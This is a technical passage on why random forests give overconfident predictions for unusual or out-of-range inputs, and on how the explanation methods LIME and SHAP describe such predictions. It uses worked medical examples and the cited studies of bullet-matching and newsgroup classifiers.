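Analysts can reveal this overconfidence by grouping test cases before comparing confidence with outcomes. With their neural networks, Yuksekgonul and colleagues grouped labelled inputs by both confidence and atypicality, then subtracted each group's accuracy from its confidence. The same procedure works for forests because it needs only a confidence, a measure of atypicality and a known outcome for each case.

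This design gives a real error rate for unusual cases, but small numbers limit its precision. Suppose a test set includes eleven patients over 90, and the forest predicts all eleven correctly with a confidence of 0.95 or more. If its true accuracy for such patients were only 0.80, it would still get all eleven right with a probability of 0.8^11, or about 0.09. The result does little to confirm the stated confidence. Hospitals have fewer records of more unusual patients, and no patients have an impossible combination of values.

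### Inputs from another source

When there are no outcomes, researchers usually test whether a model is less certain about unfamiliar inputs than about familiar ones. In *Trust Issues*, an early test of this kind on medical tables, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) checked whether a wide range of uncertainty-estimation techniques could identify out-of-distribution patients in electronic health records. They used realistic, clinically relevant groups of patients rather than artificial inputs. Almost all the techniques failed to give convincing results, which partly disagrees with earlier findings. This kind of test measures how well an uncertainty score identifies unusual patients, but not how often the predictions for those patients are wrong.

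In simulations with only two features, Dey and colleagues found that forests gave confidence close to 1 well outside the training data. Haas and Hüllermeier (2025) tested boosted trees on 23 real tabular datasets with ordered classes, such as wine ratings, in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*. On each dataset they trained ten boosted models, fitting each tree to a random half of the training data. They then mixed the test cases with an equal number of unfamiliar inputs, whose numerical values came from a dataset about songs and whose categorical values were random.

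The score for each dataset is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a random test case. A score of 0.5 means uncertainty does not separate the two groups, and a score below 0.5 means the unfamiliar inputs tend to get more certain predictions. The table gives scores for eight of the datasets, first for the uncertainty of the ten models' averaged probabilities and then for the disagreement between the models. Both measures use entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely.

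| Dataset | Uncertainty of the averaged probabilities | Disagreement between models |
|---|---|---|
| New Thyroid | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Red Wine | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Wisconsin Breast Cancer | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Boston Housing | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Machine CPU | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Heart | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| ERA | 0.26 | 0.99 |
| ESL | 0.09 | 0.58 |

Haas and Hüllermeier state as a general rule that unfamiliar inputs lead to high uncertainty in boosted trees, although elsewhere they explain this by saying that such inputs "presumably" end up in mixed leaves. Their scores support a weaker claim. The averaged probabilities were less certain for unfamiliar inputs on 16 of the 23 datasets, though only slightly on a few of them, and more certain on the other seven. On ESL, the unfamiliar input got the more certain prediction in about 91% of pairs.

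Disagreement between the models was sometimes a better signal than the averaged probabilities. On ERA, it separated the unfamiliar inputs from the test cases almost perfectly, even though the averaged probabilities were more certain for the unfamiliar inputs. On Heart, both scores were below 0.5, so a user would have had no warning from either measure. On Wisconsin Breast Cancer, only the averaged probabilities provided a warning.

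Boosted trees still did better than neural networks when scored on the average uncertainty of the individual models. When Haas and Hüllermeier repeated the experiment with ensembles of small neural networks, this score was below 0.35 on every dataset, so single networks were consistently more certain about unfamiliar inputs than about familiar ones. For the boosted models, the score was above 0.5 on the same 16 datasets as before.

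These scores compare a model's uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs with its uncertainty on test cases, so they don't show how high either one is. A model that gave a confidence of 0.97 to every unfamiliar input and 0.99 to every test case would get a perfect score of 1, despite being almost certain about both. The experiment also can't count wrong predictions, because a song has no correct wine rating. It can show that a model fails to become less certain where it has no relevant data, which is a reason to distrust its confidence there.

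### When an extreme reading deserves a confident prediction

A near-certain prediction for an extreme input may be correct. If the risk of a disease rises steadily with a blood marker, a patient whose reading is far above the training range should have a very high risk. The simulation by Barreñada and colleagues behaves this way because it uses a logistic model, in which the true risk approaches 0 or 1 as an informative numerical feature becomes more extreme.

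In such a case the forest may even be underconfident, since its output stays constant beyond the last threshold. Suppose the true risk is 0.90 at a reading of 300 and each doubling of the reading adds 1 to the log-odds. At a reading of 1,200 the log-odds are 2.2 + 2 = 4.2, so the true risk is 0.985. A forest whose outermost leaves contain 90% positive cases still predicts a risk of 0.90.

This argument is reasonable for readings moderately above the training range, where doctors have independent reasons to expect the trend to continue. It also depends on the trend not reversing. Very low and very high blood pressure are both dangerous, so a forest trained only on patients with low to normal pressure would learn that risk falls as pressure rises, and would predict low risk for a patient with a dangerously high reading.

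The reading must also be genuine, which is doubtful for a value of 100,000 when the training maximum is 400. Suppose that nine in ten such readings are typing errors unrelated to the patient's condition, and that every patient with a genuine reading this high has a malignant tumour. When the reading is an error, only the patient's age is informative. For the 25-year-old in the ten-tree example, the training data then suggest a risk of 0.10, so the overall probability is

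0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.19

The forest with single splits gives this patient 0.64, and the version with full-depth age trees gives 1.00. For the 75-year-old, the same calculation gives 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.91, so the single-split forest's prediction of 0.96 would be nearly right, but mostly because of the patient's age.

Simulations cannot establish in general how often the confidence is wrong. A researcher who simulates patients knows the true risk at every reading and can calculate the forest's exact error, even far outside the training range. But the researcher also chose how the risk behaves there. The forest turns out to be underconfident if the risk keeps rising and overconfident if it falls again. The training data can be the same in both simulations, because the two risk curves may differ only at readings that no training patient has. For a real patient with an extreme reading,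 a confident prediction needs other evidence to support it, such as clinical studies of patients with similar readings or a repeat of the blood test.

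## What does a local explanation of such a prediction show?

LIME and SHAP, two common local explanation methods, score each feature by how much it raised or lowered a prediction. For input A, the 75-year-old with a marker reading of 100,000, both methods attribute the ten-tree forest's probability of 0.96 mostly to the high marker and partly to age. This correctly describes the forest, but a 75-year-old with a reading of 150 gets exactly the same explanation, so a doctor cannot learn from it that no training patient had a reading above 400.

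### Imitating a model around one input

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed explaining a prediction with a local surrogate, a much simpler model that imitates the original near that one input. They called the method LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). In their opening example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this list with medical knowledge before deciding whether to accept the prediction.

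LIME chooses the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model's probability for one class. L measures how badly the surrogate reproduces f on altered copies of the input, and the weights π make copies close to the input count more. Ω(g) penalises complexity, for example by limiting the number of features in the list. With a linear surrogate, L is a weighted sum of squared differences:

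L = Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

The sum runs over the altered copies z. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate reproduces the model's outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues require high fidelity only near the input, because a list short enough to read can rarely describe a whole model.

LIME uses only a model's outputs, so it can explain a forest, a set of boosted trees or a neural network in the same way. However, it cannot use information inside a forest, such as the number of training cases in each leaf.

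### LIME for tables, step by step

LIME's default version for tabular data sorts the values of each numerical feature into bins before it fits the surrogate. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed this version mathematically in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. The ten-tree forest can illustrate each step.

LIME first divides every feature at its quartiles into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training cases. Suppose the boundaries are 40, 80 and 140 for the marker and 42, 55 and 68 for age. The middle boundaries, 80 and 55, are the medians and also the forest's two thresholds. Input A falls in the top bin for both features.

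LIME then creates the altered copies by picking one of the four bins at random for each feature of each copy and drawing a value within that bin. It draws from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the training cases in the bin, truncated at the bin's edges. LIME treats the features separately, so a copy can combine an age of 25 with a reading of 300 even if hardly any real patient has both. The forest computes a probability for every copy.

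Next, each copy receives a weight:

π_i = exp(−m_i / (2ν²))

Here m_i is the number of features on which copy i and the input are in different bins, and ν is the kernel width, which controls how fast the weights fall. In *lime tabular*, the LIME source file for tabular data, the default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. With two features, ν is 1.06 and 2ν² is 2.25. (Garreau and von Luxburg put the factor 0.75 under the root, which would make ν 1.22.) The default weights are as follows:

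| Features on which copy and input share a bin | Share of the copies | Weight of each copy | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6% | 1.00 | 12% |
| One | 38% | 0.64 | 45% |
| Neither | 56% | 0.41 | 43% |

Copies that differ from the input on both features make up 43% of the total weight. With so few features, a "local" explanation of input A therefore also depends heavily on how the forest treats young patients with low readings.

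Finally, LIME fits a linear regression to the forest's outputs by weighted least squares:

g(z) = β_0 + β_1 z_1 + β_2 z_2

The variable z_1 is 1 if a copy is in the same marker bin as the input and 0 otherwise, and z_2 is defined the same way for age. The user sees the coefficients β_1 and β_2 next to their bins, such as "marker > 140". The software also adds a small penalty on large coefficients, but Garreau and von Luxburg found that it makes almost no difference with the default of 5,000 copies and an ordinary kernel width.

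### Why only the bins matter

None of these steps uses the input's exact values. LIME draws the copies from bins that depend only on the training data, and the weights and the variables z depend only on which bins the input occupies. Garreau and von Luxburg conclude that two inputs in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from random variation in the copies. They checked this with a model trained on wine measurements. They explained one prediction, then explained predictions for new inputs drawn from the same bins. The explanations were indistinguishable after allowing for that variation.

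This gives the explanations some stability, because a small change in the input usually leaves it in the same bins, but crossing a boundary can change the explanation abruptly. Using bins also limits fidelity. If a forest had a threshold at 200, inside the top marker bin, it could give quite different probabilities to patients with readings of 150 and 250. LIME would produce the same surrogate for both patients, so the surrogate's output could match the forest's probability for at most one of them.

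Garreau and von Luxburg prove their result only for inputs within the range of the training data, which excludes input A. Beyond that range, the explanation depends on how the software assigns a bin. The code in *lime tabular* passes the input to a separate discretizer without first checking whether its values are in range. A similar discretizer in another library, shown in Seldon's *Source code for alibi_detect.utils.discretizer*, has no outer limits on its end bins. Any value above the last boundary goes in the top bin, so a reading of 100,000 lands in the same bin as a reading of 150. The calculations below assume that LIME's discretizer follows the same rule.

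LIME still gives the copies readings that a real patient could have had. According to Garreau and von Luxburg, the top bin it draws values from ends at the training maximum, which is 400 for the marker. LIME's code also includes the original input as the first of its 5,000 rows, so the forest processes the reading of 100,000 only once.

### The explanation of input A

The ten-tree forest's output is the sum of one part for the marker and one for age, which makes it easy to explain exactly. For such models, Garreau and von Luxburg derive a formula for the explanation's coefficients. With quartile bins, a feature's coefficient is the average of its part in the input's own bin minus the average over the other three bins. The kernel width cancels out.

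| Quartile bin | Marker's part of the output | Age's part of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 | 0.04 |
| Second | 0 | 0.04 |
| Third | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Top | 0.60 | 0.36 |

For input A, the marker's coefficient is 0.60 − (0 + 0 + 0.60)/3 = 0.40, and the coefficient for age is 0.36 − (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.36)/3 = 0.21. The intercept is the surrogate's output for a copy that shares neither bin with the input. It equals the sum of the two averages over the other bins, 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. The same calculation for the other patients gives this table:

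| Input | Marker | Age | Intercept | Marker's coefficient | Age's coefficient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 75 | 0.35 | +0.40 | +0.21 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary older patient | 150 | 75 | 0.35 | +0.40 | +0.21 | 0.96 |
| B | 100,000 | 25 | 0.45 | +0.40 | −0.21 | 0.64 |
| Ordinary younger patient | 150 | 25 | 0.45 | +0.40 | −0.21 | 0.64 |
| Negative reading | −50 | 25 | 0.65 | −0.40 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

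The sums equal the forest's probabilities in every row, and the signs are right. A high marker raises the probability of malignancy, and a low age reduces it. The explanation for B is particularly useful because it shows that the two features conflict, which keeps the probability down to 0.64. However, it does not show that B's reading is impossible. For the negative reading, LIME presents a marker of 40 or less as good evidence that the tumour is benign, which would be reasonable for a real reading of 20.

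A more confident forest gets an even simpler explanation. If the age trees also split on the marker until every leaf is pure, the forest outputs 1.00 for every patient with a high reading, whatever their age. The marker's coefficient for A then rises to +0.67, the age coefficient drops to zero, and the intercept is 0.33. Garreau and von Luxburg show that LIME gives a zero coefficient to any feature that does not affect the model's output, again apart from sampling noise. The explanation is correct about the forest, but a doctor may find a prediction of 1.00 with one strong, medically sensible reason more convincing than the previous prediction, even though the training data are the same.

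### How well the surrogate fits

A surrogate can reproduce the forest exactly at one input and still describe its surroundings poorly. For input A, the surrogate separates the top marker bin from the other three, but the forest's threshold of 80 separates the top two bins from the bottom two. The same mismatch affects age. The consequences are large for some of the copies:

| Copy's marker | Copy's age | Forest | Surrogate for A |
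|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 75 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 75 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| 30 | 75 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 150 | 60 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 25 | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The forest gives this older patient a probability of 0.96 whether the marker reading is 100 or 150, although a reader of the explanation might infer that the probability would be much lower at 100. The boundary in the label "marker > 140" comes from LIME's quartiles, and no tree in the forest uses it.

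The surrogate's fit is usually measured by the share of the weighted variance in the forest's outputs that it explains. With the default weights, each copy has a 0.34 probability of falling in the input's bin on a given feature and a 0.56 probability of being above the forest's threshold on that feature. The weighted variance of the forest's outputs is then 0.1139, of which the surrogate explains 0.0463, or about 41%. With the kernel width that Garreau and von Luxburg give, the share would be 39%.

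Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating the surrogate's fidelity on the altered copies and showing it to the user. LIME's code stores a score with each explanation, and a score of 0.41 would be a good reason not to use the coefficients to predict what happens if the marker changes. But it would not identify input A as unusual, because the score depends on the same bins, copies and weights as the coefficients, so the ordinary patient with a reading of 150 also gets 0.41.

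### Copies drawn near the input

If an analyst turns the bins off, LIME fits a regression to the feature values themselves, measured in standard deviations. The code also has an option to centre the copies on the input instead of on the average training case. With both settings changed, the copies are close to input A, and the explanation is very different.

Suppose the marker has a standard deviation of 80 in the training data. The copies of input A have readings such as 99,900 or 100,110. A copy would have to be more than 1,200 standard deviations from the input to fall below the forest's threshold of 80, so all six marker trees output 1.0 for every copy. The marker's coefficient is therefore zero, apart from sampling noise. Age keeps a small positive coefficient because the forest gives a lower probability to copies younger than 55, which make up about one in eleven if age has a standard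 deviation of 15 years.

The marker's coefficients of +0.40 with bins and zero without them are compatible because they measure different things. The version with bins compares a reading in the top quartile with readings in the other quartiles, while the version without them measures how the probability responds to a modest change from 100,000, and the probability does not change. Garreau and von Luxburg mention earlier work showing that LIME without bins comes close to methods based on the gradient, the rate at which a model's output changes as a feature changes. A forest's gradient is zero everywhere except at its thresholds, where the output jumps.

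The coefficient is zero because the output is constant beyond the last threshold, but a zero is a poor warning sign that a patient is outside the training range. A patient with a reading of 390, which is within the range, might also get a coefficient near zero, since few copies would fall below 80. The user might also conclude that the marker was irrelevant to the prediction, when it added 0.60 to the probability through the six marker trees.

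If the analyst turns off the bins but leaves the copies centred on the average training case, all the copies are so far from input A that their weights are too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. Only the original row counts in the regression, so both coefficients are zero and the intercept is 0.96. A user might well notice an explanation in which no feature matters. But this happens only at large distances, and a reading slightly above the training maximum would still produce ordinary coefficients.

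### SHAP values for the same forest

SHAP divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. It uses Shapley's rule from game theory, which adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages these changes over all possible orders. Until a feature is added, SHAP averages over its possible values. The simplest approach is to treat the features as independent, so that a patient's marker does not affect which ages go into the average.

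In the ten-tree forest, half the training patients are above each threshold, so the average prediction is 0.50. If the marker of input A comes first, the six marker trees output 1.0 and the age trees still average 0.5. The expected output becomes 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, an increase of 0.30. Adding age then raises it to 0.96, an increase of 0.16. In the other order, age raises the output from 0.50 to 0.66 and the marker raises it from 0.66 to 0.96. The increases are the same, because the forest's output is a sum of separate parts for the two features. The SHAP values are therefore

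0.50 + 0.30 (marker) + 0.16 (age) = 0.96

LIME's coefficients of +0.40 and +0.21 are larger than the SHAP values because LIME compares the input's bin with the other three bins, while SHAP compares the input with the average over all patients, including those in the same bin. In this forest, each feature's SHAP value is exactly three quarters of its LIME coefficient.

SHAP values always add up to the prediction. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that LIME with bins does not have this property in general, although its coefficients happen to add up here. SHAP also uses each feature's exact value instead of its quartile, but this makes no difference for input A, because the forest's output is the same for every reading above 80. The marker gets a SHAP value of +0.30 whether the reading is 81, 150 or 100,000.

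A linear model would behave differently. Garreau and von Luxburg give the SHAP value of feature j in such a model as

λ_j (x_j − average of x_j)

where λ_j is the feature's coefficient in the model. Suppose a linear risk score adds 0.01 points per unit of the marker and the average reading is 100. A reading of 150 contributes 0.5 points, and a reading of 100,000 contributes 999 points. Nobody could overlook the second number. SHAP divides up whatever the model outputs, so an extreme value stands out in the explanation only if the model reacts to it, and a forest stops reacting after its last threshold.

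### The newsgroup demonstration

LIME has helped people find serious faults in random forests, and an early example shows the kind of fault it is good at finding. The 2016 blog post *LIME* describes a forest of 500 trees that classified newsgroup posts as Christianity or atheism. The forest classified 92.4% of the test posts correctly, which was surprisingly high for two topics that share so many words.

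For text, LIME creates the altered copies by deleting words from the post, then fits a linear surrogate with one variable per word. In the blog post's example, LIME uses six words to explain why the forest correctly classified a test post as atheism. Several of them, including "Posting", "Host" and "NNTP", came from the message header and had nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 21.6% of the training posts, but in only two posts from the Christianity class. The test posts had the same pattern, so the test accuracy did not expose the problem. Such a forest would be of little use on documents that cover the same topics but lack these headers.

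The coefficients also give a rough estimate of how removing the words would change the prediction. The forest gave the post a probability of 0.57 for atheism. "Host" and "NNTP" contributed 0.14 and 0.12, so deleting both should reduce the probability to about 0.31 and change the predicted class.

The fault lay more in the dataset than in the forest. Ribeiro and colleagues found that a support vector machine, a different type of classifier, reached 94% accuracy on the same two topics and also relied on "Posting" and "Host". They report that even after the headers were removed, the classifier used the names of people who posted often, which would not generalise either.

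This success doesn't carry over directly to input A. The explained newsgroup post was quite typical of its dataset, and the forest's confidence in its prediction was low. The explanation exposed the fault because "Posting" is obviously not evidence of atheism. For input A, the reason for the prediction is medically sound. A high marker does point to malignancy, and the training data support that link for readings up to 400. A list of reasons is unlikely to reveal that the fault is in applying the link to a reading of 100,000.

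### What an expert can read from the display

LIME's display for input A shows the doctor the predicted probability, the bins "marker > 140" and "age > 68", and a positive coefficient for each. From this the doctor can tell which features mattered and roughly how much each raised or lowered the probability. If a forest had learned that a high marker indicates a benign tumour, the doctor would immediately see that the coefficient had the wrong sign. The doctor can also see when two features conflict, as they do for B.

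The display can also contain the suspicious value itself. As well as the list of bins and coefficients, the code in *lime tabular* builds a table of each feature's name and actual value, where the reading appears as 100000.00. A doctor who knows the blood test may recognise this as a typing error, but only from their own knowledge, because LIME formats and colours the row exactly as it would for a reading of 150. Experiments with real users would be needed to show whether experts notice such errors in practice.

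Domain knowledge helps less when a value is possible but absent from the training data. If a forest trained on elderly male veterans is given the healthy pregnant woman's record, the explanation might list her low blood pressure and young age as reasons for a low risk. A doctor would find both reasons plausible and could not tell that the training data included no pregnant patients.

Neither LIME nor SHAP shows how far an input is from the training data or how many training cases are behind a prediction. Suppose the ten-tree forest had learned from 20 patients instead of 200, with the same thresholds and the same proportions in every leaf. Each marker leaf would contain 10 patients instead of 100, but the forest's output would be the same for every input. With the same quartiles, LIME would produce the same coefficients, and the SHAP values would also be unchanged.

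The LIME software could supply some of the missing information. It uses the training data to compute the quartiles, and users who prefer not to share the data can instead provide summary statistics, which must include each feature's minimum and maximum. A note that the highest training reading was 400 would alert a doctor to input A. Like any check on single features, it would not flag the patient who weighs 4 kg and is 180 cm tall.

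## When does the explanation itself mislead?

A local explanation can accurately describe a bad prediction or misdescribe any prediction, and the difference matters to a doctor who uses the explanation as a check. Garreau and von Luxburg recall a model of pneumonia deaths that predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for other patients, probably because hospitals treated them faster. A faithful explanation would list asthma among the reasons for a low risk, and a doctor would object. An unfaithful one might omit asthma or show it raising the risk, and the doctor could approve a dangerous model.

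LIME's explanation of input A, the 75-year-old with a marker reading of 100,000, correctly identifies the features behind the forest's prediction. It doesn't show that the training data lacked similar cases, but a doctor who doubts the reading can at least see that the prediction depends on it. An unfaithful explanation would lead the doctor to check features that the forest didn't use. A case from forensic science shows how much a linear surrogate can differ from the forest it approximates.

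### The bullet-matching case

A gun barrel leaves fine scratches (striae) on the raised panels (lands) of a bullet. Hare, Hofmann and Carriquiry scanned the lands of test bullets and trained a forest of 300 trees to predict whether two lands came from the same gun. The forest uses nine features that measure how similar the scratches are, such as the number of consecutive matching striae. Goode (2019), in *Visual Diagnostics for a Model Explainer*, reports that it classified every pair of bullets in a test set correctly and had an error rate of 0.39% on pairs of lands. She argues for explaining its predictions anyway, because understanding the forest could help to improve it, firearm examiners could assess its predictions, and a jury would need an explanation.

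The forest's low error rate partly reflects how rare matches are. According to the error table in Goode's *An Application of LIME to a Random Forest* (2019), the forest wrongly declared a match for 21 of the 81,820 pairs of lands that did not match, but missed 363 of the 1,208 pairs that did (30%).

*Using LIME to Interpret a Random Forest Model*, a poster from the same project, applies LIME to the forest's predictions for a new set of bullet scans. In one case, the forest predicted a non-match for two lands on bullets from the same gun. LIME's default settings in R produced an explanation with bars that supported a match. The package's three other ways of simulating the altered copies also gave strange results.

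A bar that points away from the prediction can be accurate. For input B, the 25-year-old with the same impossible reading, LIME correctly shows the low age reducing the probability of malignancy. The bullet explanations were suspect because the surrogates fitted the forest very poorly under all four methods. Their bars happened to point toward the correct answer, but the fit was too poor for an examiner to treat them as evidence of uncertainty in the forest.

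For another pair of lands, Goode prints the numbers. The forest correctly gave this pair a match probability of 0, and LIME selected three features for its surrogate:

0.700 (intercept) − 0.044 + 0.039 − 0.034 = 0.661

The surrogate therefore predicts a match probability of 0.66, while the forest predicts 0. The surrogate explains less than 5% of the variance in the forest's outputs, compared with 41% in the calculation for input A. The three bars look unremarkable by themselves, and a user would notice the contradiction only by comparing the surrogate's output with the forest's.

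The bins probably contributed to the poor fit. For a feature called ccf, which measures how well two scratch patterns correlate, LIME's quartile boundaries were 0.21, 0.27 and 0.35. Goode also used a decision tree to find boundaries that separate matches from non-matches. These were 0.49, 0.58, 0.69 and 0.78, all inside LIME's top bin. Since only about 1.5% of the training pairs match, the quartiles mostly divide the non-matches from one another, and LIME cannot distinguish a correlation of 0.40 from one of 0.90.

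These early figures need some caution because several of them used a different dataset from the one that trained the forest, according to *LIME Research*, the repository for the project's working notes. The 2019 slides may have the same problem. A feature called D lies between 1.4 and 2.9 in the first training rows they print but near 0.0015 in the first test rows, which looks like a change of unit. If LIME drew its copies from data in the wrong unit, the forest was scoring copies outside its training range. According to the repository, the published paper, Goode and Hofmann (2021), *Visual diagnostics of an explainer model*, uses the correct data. That paper still presents bullet examples in which the explanation depends on LIME's settings and the surrogate oversimplifies the forest.

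### Plots for checking an explainer

Goode and Hofmann designed plots to show such problems across a whole test set. In *Visual Diagnostics of a Model Explainer*, Goode and Hofmann describe how to compute the values. The analyst applies LIME to K predictions and calculates

MSE = Σ (forest's probability − surrogate's probability)² / (K − 1)

The analyst repeats this for each combination of settings and plots the errors side by side, along with the average share of variance that the surrogates explain. Both measures are necessary because the surrogate for input A matches the forest exactly at the input, and so adds nothing to the MSE, but describes the forest poorly around it.

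Another plot is a heatmap in which each row is a prediction, each column is a combination of settings, and the colour shows which feature LIME ranks first. Goode and Hofmann's version has 20 columns, one for each combination of four binning methods and five bin counts (two to six). If the settings made no difference, every row would be a single colour. If the explanations were also local, the colour would tend to vary from row to row.

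The bullet data instead produced vertical stripes, most clearly for bins of equual width. In a striped column, LIME ranks the same feature first for many different pairs of lands, and changing the number of bins can change which feature ranks first. The explanation an examiner sees then reflects the software's settings more than the two bullets.

Garreau and von Luxburg show one way the number of bins can decide a coefficient. They used LIME to explain a linear model at a central point of data spread evenly between −10 and 10. With four bins per feature, LIME gave clear coefficients. With five, the input fell in the middle bin, whose average equals the average of the others, and every coefficient dropped to nearly zero. The example shows that an important feature can disappear from the explanation when only the bins change, though it does not prove that the same mechanism caused the stripes.

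Choosing the bins with a tree reduced the error on the bullet data, but the fit remained poor. Goode suspects a linear regression is too unlike a forest and proposes using a tree as the surrogate.

### Artefacts on trees

The proof by Garreau and von Luxburg supports this suspicion for individual trees. When the kernel is wide, so that all copies count about equally, LIME's coefficient for a feature is

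average output over copies in the input's bin for that feature − average output over all other copies

The first average includes copies that share only one bin with the input. A leaf with a high output can therefore raise a feature's coefficient even if the leaf is far from the input, as long as it overlaps the input's bin for that feature.

Garreau and von Luxburg show that a local explanation can give a high coefficient to a feature that has no effect on the model's output near the input. They fitted a tree to a function of two features that is flat except for one bump, then explained its output at a point on the bump and at two distant points with the same value of the first feature. That feature kept a high coefficient at both distant points, although the tree's output is flat around them.

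The effect is easy to reproduce with the blood marker. Suppose a tree outputs 1 if the marker is above 140 and the patient is older than 68, and 0 otherwise. These thresholds coincide with LIME's top quartile boundaries, so the bins themselves cause no mismatch. With the default kernel, the formula of Garreau and von Luxburg gives these coefficients:

| Marker | Age | Tree's output | Marker's coefficient | Age's coefficient |
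|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 75 | 1 | +0.34 | +0.34 |
| 150 | 25 | 0 | +0.22 | −0.11 |
| 30 | 25 | 0 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

The second row is misleading. For a 25-year-old, this tree outputs 0 at every marker reading, so the marker has no effect on the prediction unless the age also changes. But LIME attributes a 0.22 increase in the probability of malignancy to the high marker, because it averages over copies of all ages, including those over 68.

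The ten-tree forest avoids this artefact because each tree uses only one feature, so the forest's output is a sum of single-feature terms. Deeper trees test combinations of features, and Garreau and von Luxburg note that their result extends to forests if one considers all the rectangles formed by the trees' combined splits. They expect the artefacts to be less visible with many features, since inputs then line up with a given rectangle less often. They also suggest weighting the copies by their actual distance from the input instead of counting shared bins. With few features, the artefact may well appear for an unusual combination, such as a high marker in a young patient, because the input shares one value with a large group of training cases and differs from them on the other.

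### Fidelity measured on forests

In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) trained a default scikit-learn forest on 1,000 points in two interlocking half-moons and compared its decision boundary with LIME's linear approximation around three points. The approximations all had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary ran in different directions near each point. LIME was reproducing the overall shape of the boundary instead of the part nearest to the input.

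To quantify this, they drew points evenly within a sphere around each input and checked how well the surrogate matched the forest's classes at those points. It matched them less well in small spheres than in large ones. As an alternative to LIME, they searched outwards from the input for the nearest point with a different predicted class and fitted the surrogate around that point. On the half-moons, this raised average local fidelity from 0.89 with default LIME to 0.97, although just narrowing LIME's kernel raised it to 0.96. The gain was larger on a credit dataset, where the alternative scored 0.85, default LIME 0.67 and LIME with the narrower kernel 0.70.

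This approach would not reveal the problem with input A. The ten-tree forest changes its prediction from malignant to benign only when the marker falls to 80, far below A's reading. The surrogate would describe the forest around 80, where there are many training cases, and would correctly show that the marker is decisive there.

In a more recent comparison, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, tested LIME against two methods that sample copies directly from the neighbourhood of the input. LEMON keeps LIME's linear surrogate. HF-LIME, their own method, uses a surrogate made of connected straight pieces that can bend where the model's output changes. They measured the typical difference between surrogate and model (the root mean squared error) on 50,000 new copies around each input. With LIME's default kernel width, the errors for forests of 200 trees were as follows:

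| Dataset | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.376 | 0.124 | 0.065 |
| Diabetes | 0.247 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| Breast cancer | 0.367 | 0.065 | 0.040 |
| Credit | 0.320 | 0.145 | 0.090 |
| Liver | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.068 |

LIME's average error is about 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, large enough to turn a likely diagnosis into an unlikely one. LEMON reduces it to about 0.11 without changing the type of surrogate. Much of LIME's error therefore comes from where it places the copies. The comparison somewhat favours the newer methods, because they learn from copies with the same distribution as the test copies. Shrestha and colleagues were also evaluating their own proposal. At a kernel width of 0.1, LIME's error was only 0.041 on the wine forest but still 0.209 on the liver forest.

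A surrogate can have a low error even when the training data do not support the forest's prediction. If every copy of input A has a reading near 100,000 and an age near 75, the ten-tree forest outputs 0.96 for all of them, and a surrogate that always outputs 0.96 has an error of zero. Fidelity is easiest to achieve where the forest's output is constant, as it is everywhere beyond the last threshold.

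### Variation between runs

LIME draws perturbed copies of an input at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, measured this variation on simulated data with eight features. A known decision tree divided the data into six regions, and only three features determined the class within each region. The researchers trained a random forest and a boosted model, chose one point per region, ran LIME 100 times on each point and recorded the three features it selected each time.

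LIME's selection of features varied between runs. It also tended to choose the features that divided the data into regions, even where other features determined the class. A forest that had failed to learn the rule within a region could produce the same result. In one region, however, sampling ten times closer to the point recovered the three correct features, so the forest had evidently learned them there and LIME's wide sampling had hidden them.

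Explanations of other forests were steadier. Zhang and colleagues found little variation between runs on a forest that imitated COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Goode found that the two most important features in the bullet data were fairly consistent over ten repetitions, even though the surrogates fitted badly and the explanations changed with the settings.

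Repeating LIME is therefore a limited test. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows, so an analyst can reduce random variation by using more copies. But these values still include any error from the bins or the linear surrogate, so an explanation can be wrong even if it is the same in every run.

### Copies unlike any real case

Even a surrogate that fits well describes only how the forest behaves on the perturbed copies it was fitted to, and many of those copies may be unlike any real case. LIME samples each feature separately, so, as Garreau and von Luxburg point out, the copies keep none of the correlations in the training data.

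The ten-tree forest shows how much this can matter. Only 20 of its 200 training patients combine a high marker with a low age or a low marker with a high age, but half of LIME's copies do. The forest also performs worst on these combinations, with a probability of 0.64 for the ten malignant cases and 0.36 for the ten benign ones.

In the full-depth version of this forest, the age trees also split on the marker, and this changes the explanation. The two forests nearly agree on the other 180 training patients, with probabilities of 0.96 and 1.00 for the malignant cases and 0.04 and 0.00 for the benign ones. But for input A, LIME gives age a coefficient of 0.21 in the first forest and zero in the full-depth one. Most of that gap comes from the rare combinations, where the forests' predictions differ by 0.36. An explanation of an ordinary patient can therefore depend on predictions for kinds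 of patients that are almost absent from the data.

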